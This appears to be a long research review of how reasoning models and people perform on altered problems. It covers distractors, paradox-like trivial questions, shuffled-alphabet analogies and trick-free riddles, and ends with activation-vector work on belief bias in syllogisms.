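In the ranking test with five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek-R1 had the most dramatic drop, from 70% accuracy in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. The budget test showed no such decline. Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B also did worse in their longer answers in the ranking test, but they improved in the budget test when they went from no thinking to a little. R1's drop is therefore weak evidence that thinking longer causes errors. Opus 4's smaller drop is better evidence because it appeared in both tests.

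The readable reasoning shows how the errors arise. A model typically starts with the distractors, considers the simple answer, and then returns to the distractors. Similarly, Jang and colleagues found that models solving changed puzzles often understood the question early but later dropped a condition. Gema and colleagues also noticed that models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which helps with most problems.

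The harmful distractors looked like harder problems that the model might be expected to solve. Irrelevant text alone isn't enough to cause the decline. Irrelevant claims about AI alignment, cognitive biases or philosophy lowered accuracy by at most about two points, and longer thinking did no clear harm to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 or o4-mini on school arithmetic problems with easy irrelevant sentences.

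### Trivial questions dressed as famous paradoxes

Gema and colleagues wrote another 812 questions that are worded like well-known paradoxes but are trivial to answer. The birthday paradox is the surprising fact that among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. In the imitation, a room of *n* people has a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday, but the question is how many rooms there are, and the answer is one.

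Models often began by likening the problem to the birthday paradox, then tried to apply the paradox's solution. Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate as their reasoning budgets grew.

The researchers also surrounded some of these questions with up to seven mathematical distractors. In the budget test, this tended to make models more accurate, o3 most of all. The distractors make the famous paradox harder to recognise without making the rooms easier to count, so the result supports the idea that recognition causes some of the errors. Malek and colleagues' finding that models improved when the easy puzzles were reworded supports it too. For o3, however, the only evidence is the pattern of scores, because OpenAI does not show the model's full reasoning. The pattern also has more to do with how familiar the question looks than with how long the model thinks, since o3's accuracy was fairly stable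 when its answers were ranked from shorter to longer.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to make accuracy fall. The results show that longer thinking can cause errors on easy questions, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Tasks that require overriding a habit

An appendix to the same study reports nearly the opposite result on older tasks. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Several of the winning tasks closely resemble counterfactual variants, because the model must hold back a familiar response. Gema and colleagues ran nine of the winning tasks as budget tests on Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), o4-mini and o3 (both April 2025).

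| Task | What the model must do | Effect of longer thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat an ungrammatical sentence without correcting it | All three models improved |
| Memo Trap | Complete a well-known phrase in an unusual way, as instructed | o3 and o4-mini improved; Claude did worse with thinking on, but no worse as it thought longer |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Claude improved; o3 and o4-mini stayed about level |
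| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repetitive pattern when told to | Claude improved |
| Modus Tollens | Infer "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q" | All three stayed above 98% |
| NeQA | Answer questions that contain a negation | No clear change |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the new information that would help answer a question | No clear change |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, after examples in which good bets always won | Little change |
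| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a problem whose answer differs from a run of earlier ones | Little change |

In one Redefine example, π is redefined as 462. If the question then asks for the first digit of π, the right answer is 4, and a model that answers 3 is using the usual value of π. Similarly, a Memo Trap question might ask for a version of "absence makes the heart grow fonder" that ends in a different word.

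These results deserve as much weight as those from the counting task, because they come from the budget test, the better of the two designs, and the tasks are closer to the errors this report covers. The only clear decline in performance was Claude Sonnet 4's on Memo Trap, and it came from turning thinking on rather than from thinking longer.

Some of the flat results are uninformative because all scores on Modus Tollens, and most on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra, were nearly perfect. The tasks had also been public since 2023, so the models may have trained on them. That could explain high scores at every thinking length, but not easily why accuracy on Resisting Correction rose with longer thinking.

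### Giving up an earlier answer

The habitual answer can also be one the model has just given. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether models abandon a conclusion when new evidence overturns it. A model might be told that kitylus are normally heavy and that a certain object is a kitylu, then asked whether the object is heavy. The correct answer is yes, but it becomes no if the model is told in the next message that this object is an exception. The objects have invented names, so knowledge of the real world can't interfere.

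To measure confirmation bias, the researchers took the turns on which a model had just answered yes. They subtracted its accuracy when the next message contradicted that answer from its accuracy when the next message supported it:

$$\text{bias gap} = A_{\text{supporting evidence}} - A_{\text{contradicting evidence}}$$

A model that always answered yes would have a gap close to 1, so the measure can't separate confirmation bias from a general tendency to say yes. The table gives the gap for two kinds of conversation. In one, rules hold by default but have exceptions. In the other, members of a category inherit its properties unless something blocks them.

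| Model | Released | Thinking | Default rules | Inherited properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | Off | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | On | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | On | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Listed as a standard model | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | Listed as an ordinary model | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Thinking almost eliminated Qwen3-32B's gap on default rules. With thinking off, the model also kept its initial answer throughout 48% of the conversation stretches where the right answer changed, compared with 3% with thinking on. But the prompts told models to output only the answer word, so this compares long thinking with almost none. A short prompted chain of thought might have helped too.

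GPT-5.1 had the largest gap and revised its answer correctly only 3.5% of the time. That doesn't show that thinking fails, because Sadhu and colleagues count only GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B with thinking on as reasoning-enabled. Gemma 4 31B, also outside that group, had a small gap on default rules, so thinking isn't the only way to reduce the bias.

GPT-5-mini is the real exception. It did reason, and it recognised 95% of the contradicting messages as weakening the conclusion, but it gave the correct new answer only 20% of the time. Yet it kept its initial answer through only 2% of the stretches in which the right answer changed, so it must usually have moved away from that answer, perhaps late, or to "unknown" when the correct answer was "no". If so, "confirmation bias" describes many of its errors poorly.

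### Impossible statistics

The instructions in *DERELAB* told models that specific information could overrule a general rule, but in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, models had to decide for themselves to check a source, and thinking did not make them do it. The models read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a figure, such as the share of customers that a company keeps. An analyst who disagreed with the others claimed 75%, based on 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03%. That interval is impossibly narrow, because a sample of that size should give one of roughly 73.3 to 76.7%.

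The study measured how far the analyst moved the model's estimate. If the model's estimate is *ŷ*, the analyst's is *a* and the average of the others is *c*, then

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

An influence score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. With thinking on, the analyst's average influence on Claude Opus 4.5 across three subjects was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. Impossible statistics had slightly less influence than valid ones on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.64 against 0.72) and on GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, at high effort (0.48 against 0.58). For models run with thinking both on and off, the study reports a difference between impossible and valid statistics of no more than 0.03 in either mode, which does not match the 0.08 for Sonnet 4.5.

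When the researchers asked models to review the analyst's claim on its own, the Claude models identified the impossible interval every time, so lack of ability doesn't explain their errors in the chat. There, Sonnet 4.5's reasoning included doubts about the interval in 29% of cases, and in about half of those it still endorsed the analyst.

Explicit instructions to check statistics helped some models. When the prompt asked Opus 4.5 to check that each source's statistics were consistent, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.43, while that of valid statistics fell only from 0.68 to 0.63. For GPT-5.4, a detailed checklist lowered the influence of impossible statistics by 0.22 and that of valid ones by 0.04. Both models became clearly more sceptical of the impossible statistics than of the valid ones, contrary to the study's conclusion that prompting produced only blanket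 scepticism. That conclusion fits Claude Haiku 4.5 better, since neither instruction changed the influence of impossible statistics much.

### Decisions about people

Longer reasoning can also make a model less consistent. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, gave three open models descriptions of people and asked them to predict income, reoffending or missed credit-card payments. They made two versions of each description that differed only in the person's sex or race. The models were Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and a distillation of DeepSeek-R1, all from 2025, and each was tested with thinking on and off.

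The models gave different predictions for the two copies in 1.7% of 41,404 pairs with thinking off and in 8.6% with thinking on. Thinking removed 620 disagreements but created 3,508, and new disagreements outnumbered resolved ones for every model on every dataset.

The imbalance is less serious than it sounds, because more than 98% of pairs agreed to begin with, so even random changes would have created more disagreements than they removed. Pan and colleagues calculated that an imbalance in the same direction would arise if the two predictions in a pair changed independently. The new disagreements also didn't lean strongly in either direction overall. The model answered yes only for the man or the white person in 1,638, and only for the woman or the non-white person in 1,870.

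In some cases, the new disagreements clearly favoured one group. Among QwQ-32B's new disagreements about reoffending, the model predicted in 269 pairs that only the non-white defendant would reoffend, and in 82 that only the white defendant would. In other cases, much of the effect may be instability, where a small change of wording leads a long chain of reasoning to a different answer. Changing an irrelevant detail instead of sex or race would show how much instability to expect. Either way, thinking made these models treat otherwise identical people differently more often.

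### Distracting documents

Material that resembles the question can mislead models on hard problems as well as trivial ones. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to 11 existing tests. Some distractors were random documents or old chats, and others were passages a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows how these lookalike passages affected three reasoning models from 2025.

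| Model | 2025 AIME, clean | 2025 AIME, lookalike passage | Hard reasoning puzzles, clean | Hard reasoning puzzles, lookalike passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% | 83.2% | 70.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 90.0% | 53.0% | 33.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0% | 41.4% | 55.3% | 39.6% |

The largest drop Lee and colleagues report, 80.6% for a small distillation of R1, depends on how they average the test scores. They use the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. With an ordinary mean, the drop is still large, at about 45%.

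These scores show how much accuracy a reasoning model loses to distraction, but not whether the same model would lose less without thinking. Lee and colleagues also report that, with distractors present, accuracy fell as models used more reasoning tokens. This resembles Opus 4's decline on the counting task, but a link between reasoning length and error has the same ambiguity as the ranking test unless the researchers set the length.

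### When does extra thinking help?

The results suggest that extra thinking helps when the model understands the question but has to apply a rule that conflicts with a habit, and hurts when the model misreads the question at first, because further reasoning builds on the mistake. This is an inference from separate experiments.

| Case | The rule predicts | Result of more thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, most Qwen3 models | Help | Helped |
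| Redefined symbols, Claude Sonnet 4 | Help | Helped |
| Giving up an earlier answer, Qwen3-32B | Help | Helped |
| Changed ending to a famous phrase, Claude Sonnet 4 | Help | Hurt |
| Trivial questions framed as paradoxes, Claude Opus 4 | Harm | Hurt |
| Counting two objects, Claude Opus 4 | No harm | Hurt |

The counting task is the most serious problem for the rule, because Opus 4 read the question correctly without thinking and went wrong only when it thought for longer. Jang and colleagues' changed puzzles pose the same problem. Longer thinking can introduce a wrong reading that wasn't there at first, especially when the prompt contains something that looks more worth solving than the actual question.

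Another of Gema and colleagues' tasks supports this correction. Models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, and hours of study was by far the most useful fact. As Opus 4's reasoning budget grew, its predictions relied less on study and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. When the prompt included examples of students with their grades, accuracy no longer fell. The examples showed the model which facts mattered without changing the question.

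A better version of the rule is that extra thinking helps when the prompt makes clear what to do, and can hurt when the model must decide what matters. This explains the counting task and the selective effect of the checking instructions on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. It doesn't explain Claude Sonnet 4's trouble with famous phrases or GPT-5-mini's failure to give the right new answer. The fairness results also don't test it well, because predicting someone's income involves no stated rule and no obvious misreading.

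Researchers could use the counting task to test this directly. They could add an instruction to ignore everything between the list of objects and the question, then vary the thinking budget as before. If the better version is right, Opus 4's accuracy should fall much less as it thinks for longer.

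## How do people do on the same altered problems, and what does the comparison show?

People do better on altered riddles than on the originals, while most models do worse. People also solve simple letter puzzles about equally well in a normal or a shuffled alphabet, but GPT-4 did much worse with the shuffled one. Most of the models in these comparisons had to answer without long reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about reasoning models.

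### Riddles without the trick

For *The Riddle Riddle*, published in June 2026, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues at Princeton took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the straightforward answer is right. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes one night after Sunday.

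Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, with a one-sentence explanation. A hundred adults each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit. The scoring also accepted some unintended answers that made logical sense. In the table, a negative drop means higher accuracy on the altered version. The last column is the share of the original riddles that a model could recite almost word for word.

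| Solver | Released | Riddles | Altered riddles | Drop | Recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 50.5% | 80.5% | −30.0 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 96.0% | 86.0% | 10.0 | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 17.4 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | 73.5% | 50.7% | 22.8 | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 73.4% | 50.4% | 23.0 | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 38.7 | 30% |
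| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 42.7 | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 43.2 | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 94.3% | 47.0% | 47.3 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 63.1 | 43% |

The models averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions. Across both kinds of question, models and people were almost equally accurate (68% and 66%), so an overall score would have hidden the difference.

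Fascendini and colleagues also classified each answer by whether it came from reading the question literally or from looking for a trick. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick. Of people's errors on genuine riddles, 57.6% came from reading the question too literally. These two figures cover different riddles, so they are less informative than a comparison on the altered riddles alone, where the models looked for a trick in 49.7% of their answers and people did so in 11.6%.

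Some of the altered riddles are odd enough that a reader could reasonably suspect a mistake or a joke. For example, one asks what you call a fly with wings, and the answer is a fly. Some of the changed puzzles in earlier studies had the same problem. But people mostly took these riddles at face value, which makes it harder to excuse the models' errors as charitable readings of a question that looked wrong.

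To test memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more often it solved it and the less often it solved the altered version. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high on the original and 0.76 times as high on the altered version. If a model would otherwise answer correctly half the time, that means 59% on the original and 43% on the altered version.

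Models that could recite more of the riddles also tended to lose more points. The three that could recite the fewest lost 17 to 23 points, while five of the other six lost 39 to 63. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could recite as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but lost only ten points, so knowing the original riddle doesn't necessarily mislead a model.

Memorisation also complicates the comparison with people. The researchers excluded eight answers from participants who already knew the riddle. The study therefore compares models that know many of the originals with people who had apparently never heard them. It can't show whether someone who knows the riddle about the horse would give the old answer to the altered version. Researchers could find out by teaching people the original riddles and testing them on the altered ones days later.

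### Was thinking off?

Fascendini and colleagues state that no model answered with a thinking mode enabled, but this is hard to reconcile with their running the two Gemini Pro models at default settings. They changed the defaults only for Qwen3.5, turning thinking off because its long answers kept exceeding the request time limit.

According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, Gemini 3 models think at the "high" level by default, and Gemini 3.1 Pro does not offer the lowest level, "minimal". Gemini 2.5 Pro can't turn thinking off either. Its smallest thinking budget is 128 tokens, according to GeminiEx's *Gemini.Validation.ThinkingConfig*, a documentation page for an independent software library that connects to Google's models.

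Both Gemini Pro models therefore almost certainly thought before they answered. If so, the only model that coped well with the altered riddles was probably thinking at a high level. But Gemini 2.5 Pro must have been thinking too, and it lost 47 points. It also lost 31 points on Malek and colleagues' unpuzzles. The two Gemini models differ in age and in many other ways, so the study can't show whether thinking helped either of them.

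If the other seven models did answer without thinking, their scores reflect quick answers, while the people had no time limit. No one appears to have published a rerun with thinking on. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 would be good candidates for one, because both did badly and have a thinking mode.

### Letter puzzles in shuffled alphabets

An older dispute between psychologists and AI researchers concerns puzzles such as "If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to?" Most people answer *ijkm*. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on most types of these puzzles. They took this as evidence that the model had developed a general ability to reason by analogy.

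Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on text it had seen, since the alphabet is common on the internet. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), shuffled the alphabet and used larger steps between letters, and GPT-3 did poorly. They tested people too, but only to confirm that the new puzzles were valid.

In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave analogy puzzles to 136 people and three models without thinking modes. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new alphabet with each puzzle. People solved 75.3% of the puzzles and did about equally well in every alphabet. GPT-3 solved 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%, and both did worse as the alphabet became less familiar.

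Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the new puzzles test counting as well as analogy, so a solver that loses count will fail even if it understands the analogy. In one puzzle, the shuffled alphabet contains the stretch *k w b f z t* and, further on, *q a h v g m*. The solver is shown *qahv* changing to *qahm* and must change *kwbf* in the same way. Because *m* is two places after *v* in this alphabet, the solver has to replace *f* with the letter two places after it, which gives *kwbt*.

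Webb and colleagues tested this with a January 2024 version of GPT-4. Without code, the model solved 21.7% of the puzzles. When it could write and run code, it used the code to look up each letter's position and did about as well as the 196 people who had tried the same kinds of puzzle. The errors listed in the preprint (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) imply that it solved 70 of 120, or 58%. When the researchers told the model with code access not to run any, it solved 22.5%, so the code made the difference. Chain-of-thought prompting also helped, but GPT-4 still did much worse than people.

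On ten of the puzzles, the model had to extend a sequence by a letter two places on. It got nine wrong, and the one it got right was the only one where it used code to measure the step. This supports the counting explanation particularly well.

A critic could object that turning letters into numbers makes an unfamiliar puzzle familiar again, so the test is no longer counterfactual. Webb and colleagues accept that the model recasts the puzzle, but point out that people also solve new problems by recasting them as familiar ones. Their reply is fairly convincing because the model did this without instructions. Still, the result shows what GPT-4 could do with a tool, which people didn't need.

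Counting doesn't explain all the failures, because models also failed on variants that required no counting. In an extended study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and models grids of digits that follow a pattern, with one entry missing. The missing entry is normally at the bottom right. When the researchers moved it to a random position, people's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 77.1%, while GPT-4's fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, even though GPT-4 could correctly say where the gap was.

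One possible reason is that a model can fill a gap at the end by continuing the text, but has to work out an earlier gap from what comes before and after it. Thinking before answering might well fix that, but the researchers asked the models for only the answer.

### What children can do

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave simpler letter puzzles to adults, to children aged seven to nine, and to four models from 2024. Each solver did five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then the same kinds of puzzle in the Greek alphabet and in an invented list of symbols.

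| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

In the Latin alphabet, all four models did nearly as well as the children or better, but with symbols they all did much worse than the children. Trouble finding neighbouring letters again explains some of this, but not Claude's drop. When asked directly which symbol came one or two places before or after another, Claude did about equally well in all three alphabets.

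Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens, so the models had no room to reason in writing, and none was a reasoning model. Lewis and Mitchell also left reasoning models for later work, and no one appears to have published results from testing a reasoning model on the letter puzzles. So far, the studies have compared people who could think before answering with models that mostly had to answer at once.

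There is indirect evidence that newer models would do better. OpenAI's o3-mini was almost perfect on shift ciphers, which also require keeping track of positions in the alphabet. But those ciphers used the ordinary alphabet, and the dispute is about the shuffled one.

### Do models think longer where people do?

Besides comparing which problems people and models get wrong, researchers can compare thinking time, which might show whether both find the same problems difficult. De Varda and colleagues did this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (*PNAS*, 2025). MIT News reported that the kinds of problem that took reasoning models the most processing also took people the most time.

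Later studies have mostly, but not always, found a match between people and reasoning models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used questions about the best explanation for something. People took longer on longer questions (a correlation of 0.67), so the researchers controlled for question length. Models still tended to use more reasoning tokens on questions that took people longer, very clearly in the case of GPT-OSS-120B. The result was about the same when the researchers counted only correct answers.

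*Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested 50 items containing invented words. OpenAI's o4-mini used more tokens on items that took people longer, but the results across models did not show that token use generally tracks human effort.

A match between people and models shows that the same items are hard for both, but they may still solve them in quite different ways. For example, a schoolchild and a computer program both take longer to add numbers with more digits. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of dilemmas in content moderation, found that harder cases took both people and models more effort, but noted that such correlations don't establish any link between the underlying methods.

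Two further findings suggest that the match has little to do with deliberate thinking. Lampinen and colleagues found that models that wrote no reasoning had a weaker preference for one answer over the other on inferences and syllogisms that people answered slowly, even after the researchers accounted for the content and for whether the answers were right. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), changing how much two GPT-OSS models could think did not change how closely their effort matched people's.

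In one of their replies to published criticisms, De Varda and colleagues argue that the length of a model's written reasoning can track the effort of human thinking even if the reasoning doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. That is true, but it limits what the match between length and effort can show about the reasoning itself.

For belief bias, overall difficulty matters less than how much longer a problem takes when logic and belief conflict. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* cites work in which reasoning models used more tokens on information that contradicts common associations, much as people respond more slowly to such pairings in tests of implicit bias. This fits the prediction that conflict problems take longer. A direct test would give people and models the same syllogisms, keep the logical form constant, and measure how much extra time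 people take and how many extra tokens models use when the conclusion is unbelievable.

### Do variant drops show distance from general intelligence?

Some people treat drops on altered problems as evidence that AI is far from general intelligence, the ability to handle the full range of problems that people can. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. General intelligence includes the ability to apply a known method when familiar conditions change.
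2. A solver with this ability will do about as well on a variant as on the original.
3. Models do much worse on variants, and people don't.
4. Models therefore lack an essential part of general intelligence, and are still far from having it.

Lewis and Mitchell rely on something close to the second step, since they expect a general reasoner to do comparably well on both versions. But they conclude more narrowly that GPT models lack the robustness of human analogy-making. The Santa Fe Institute, where Mitchell works, announced the research as showing that language models still lack general reasoning skills. Stevenson and colleagues end by asking whether generalising to unfamiliar domains is what separates human intelligence from artificial general intelligence.

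The first step is reasonable, but the second is not, because the drop in score from original to altered problems is a poor measure of distance from general intelligence. A model's score on the original depends partly on memory, so a model that has memorised more can lose more points. In the riddle study, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 63 points, while Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model from 2024, lost 23. By that measure, Llama would be closer to general intelligence. Llama also scored higher on the altered riddles, so using that score alone would also rank it closer. The drop is further distorted by differences in difficulty. People scored 30 points higher when the trick was removed, which shows how much easier the altered riddles are for someone who hasn't memorised the originals.

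The third step was true of GPT-4 on simple letter puzzles, but it is no longer true in general. Changing the numbers in school mathematics problems lowered GPT-5's score by about one point, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than people on the altered riddles.

People also fail altered problems. The Plymouth students accepted most of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and most people fail Wason's card task in its abstract form. When Lewis and Mitchell made their letter puzzles harder, for example by having people carry a rule over from letters to numbers, people's average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. With three such complications, people averaged 26%, not far above GPT-4's 20%.

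*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) makes a similar reply in a dispute about language comprehension. It argues that earlier work overestimated people and underestimated models, and that both people and models had particular trouble with questions that invite a reasonable inference beyond the literal text. If failing such tests showed a lack of general intelligence, people would lack it too.

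Defenders of the argument can answer that people fail differently from models. People did badly on the hardest letter puzzles even in the normal alphabet, so the unfamiliar alphabet didn't cause their failures. On the riddles, people mostly went wrong by missing a trick, while models answered as if there were a trick when there wasn't one. A person who can't solve a hard problem may still be reasoning in a general way, but a model that solves a hard problem and fails an easier version seems to depend on having seen the hard one before.

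This is a good answer to the claim that low human scores settle the question, but it overstates the difference between people and models. People's accuracy fell substantially when a letter puzzle combined one complication with an alphabet of symbols. Belief bias and the card task also show that familiar content affects people's answers when the logic stays the same. The riddle study excluded people who already knew a stock answer, and they were the most likely to repeat one. Models may differ from people partly because their training data includes almost every popular riddle, which gives them many more stock answers to misapply.

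Problems that are new to everyone would be better evidence than variants, because nobody can remember the answer. *ARCANA* (2026) uses grid puzzles based on analogies with objects and physical events. People solved them reliably, while four reasoning models from around the end of 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) lagged behind at their default reasoning settings. With a more structured method that had them reflect on their attempts and revise them, models solved several tasks they had not solved when asked directly, so part of the gap comes from how people use the models.

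Matching people's accuracy wouldn't settle the question either. OpenAI's o3-preview beat human accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, but a model can find the right grid by a rule the puzzle's designers did not intend. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, therefore also examined the rules that models gave to explain their answers on a simpler set of puzzles.

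AI's later achievements in mathematics are the largest problem for the argument. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

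Claude can't have recalled this proof, because none existed. The result refutes the strongest reading of the variant studies, that language models can only repeat or lightly adapt solutions they have seen. It also undermines the argument that models must be far from general intelligence because they fail easy variants. Proving the hypothesis required applying known methods under new conditions for a very long time, which is the ability the variants are supposed to test.

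The proof does not show that Claude now reads altered riddles correctly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) recounts that Alpöge guided the approach, and Lean rejects any invalid step. A riddle has no such check to show a model that it has answered the original question instead of the altered one. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the riddles but only 35% of the altered versions, so a model can score high on harder questions and still misread easier ones. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions the usual name for this unevenness, "jagged intelligence".

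If general intelligence requires reliability on easy problems as well as capability on hard ones, a large drop on easy variants shows that a model falls short. But the drop does not show how far short, because its size depends on what the model has memorised and on whether it had time to reason before answering.

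## Why do the errors persist, and what removes them?

A model that gives a biased one-word verdict on a syllogism often gets it right after reasoning, so the bias doesn't simply come from an inability to do the logic. One likely cause is that models represent "valid" and "true" in similar ways. Reasoning seems to counteract this overlap without removing it. Researchers have brought the bias on syllogisms close to zero by adjusting a model's activations, by training it further, and by having it translate the argument into a form that a program can check. These remedies look less promising for altered puzzles, where models often misread the question.

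### A direction for validity and one for plausibility

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some concepts correspond to a direction in that space. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for two such directions:

1. They had a model judge syllogisms as "valid" or "invalid". Separately, they had it judge single statements, such as "all evergreens are pines", as "true" or "false".
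2. At every layer, they recorded the activations at the last token before the verdict.
3. They sorted the syllogisms by the model's own verdict, whether or not it was correct, and averaged the activations in each group. They did the same with the statements.
4. They subtracted one average from the other, which gives a vector pointing from "invalid" to "valid" and another pointing from "false" to "true".

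$$v_{\text{validity}} = \mu_{\text{valid}} - \mu_{\text{invalid}} \qquad v_{\text{plausibility}} = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

To test whether the vectors control the verdicts, they added the validity vector to the activations when the model was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was about to answer "valid". This flipped almost every verdict in some late layers but almost none in early layers. The plausibility vector did the same for "true" and "false".

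They then measured the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It was between 0.53 and 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, although the paper's text gives the lower end as 0.48. They also compared validity with two control concepts, whether a request is harmless and whether one word names a broader category than another. The similarity was 0.10 to 0.13 for one and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other.

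With a similarity of 0.6, pushing the model one unit towards "true" also moves it 0.6 units towards "valid". The plausibility vector changed judgements of validity, and the validity vector changed judgements of truth. In nine of the ten models, the mismatched vector flipped more than three quarters of the verdicts in at least one layer. In Qwen3-4B, it flipped about half at most.

The two vectors may partly represent that the model is about to say yes, because "valid" and "true" are both affirmative answers. The controls don't rule this out, since neither control concept involves agreeing with a statement. A better control would be another yes-or-no question, such as whether a number is prime.

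### Why the bias falls while the overlap stays

If reasoning separated the two concepts, their vectors should be less similar after a chain of thought. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the vectors' similarity did not differ significantly between one-word verdicts and verdicts after reasoning (p = 0.625), although the content effect fell sharply with reasoning. Testing only ten models can't rule out a small change in similarity, but a large reduction seems unlikely.

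A simplified example shows how the bias can disappear while the overlap remains. Suppose a model answers "valid" whenever an argument's position along the validity direction is above zero. Based on logic alone, an invalid argument sits at −0.4, so the model would answer correctly. A believable conclusion moves the argument one unit towards "true" and, because the two directions overlap, 0.6 units towards "valid". The argument ends up at 0.2, and the model answers incorrectly. If reasoning first moves the argument to −3, the same shift takes it only to −2.4, and the answer stays correct.

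The researchers' plots of Qwen2.5-32B's activations fit this explanation. Many arguments lay close to the boundary between the two verdicts when the model didn't reason, but formed tighter groups farther from the boundary when it did. The plots reduce thousands of dimensions to three, so they are suggestive at most.

The overlap still seems to matter. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was about 0.056 higher for each 0.1 increase in similarity. It was 0.188 higher when models answered without reasoning, about the same difference as for a 0.34 increase in similarity.

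Some of the link between similarity and bias may come from the sorting in step 3. A biased model calls many arguments with believable conclusions valid, so its "valid" group contains more of them. When Qwen2.5-32B answered in one word, 67% of the test arguments it called valid had believable conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. That difference would make the validity vector point partly towards "true" even if the model stored the two concepts separately. But it can't explain why the similarity was still high when Qwen3-14B reasoned first, because the shares were then 48% and 53%.

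Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the overlap comes from the training text. Most valid arguments that people write down have true premises, so valid arguments with false premises are rare in that text.

### How probable answers get into the reasoning

The vectors describe the model just before its verdict, but belief can also affect the reasoning that comes before. McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways o1 might still favour probable answers despite reasoning first.

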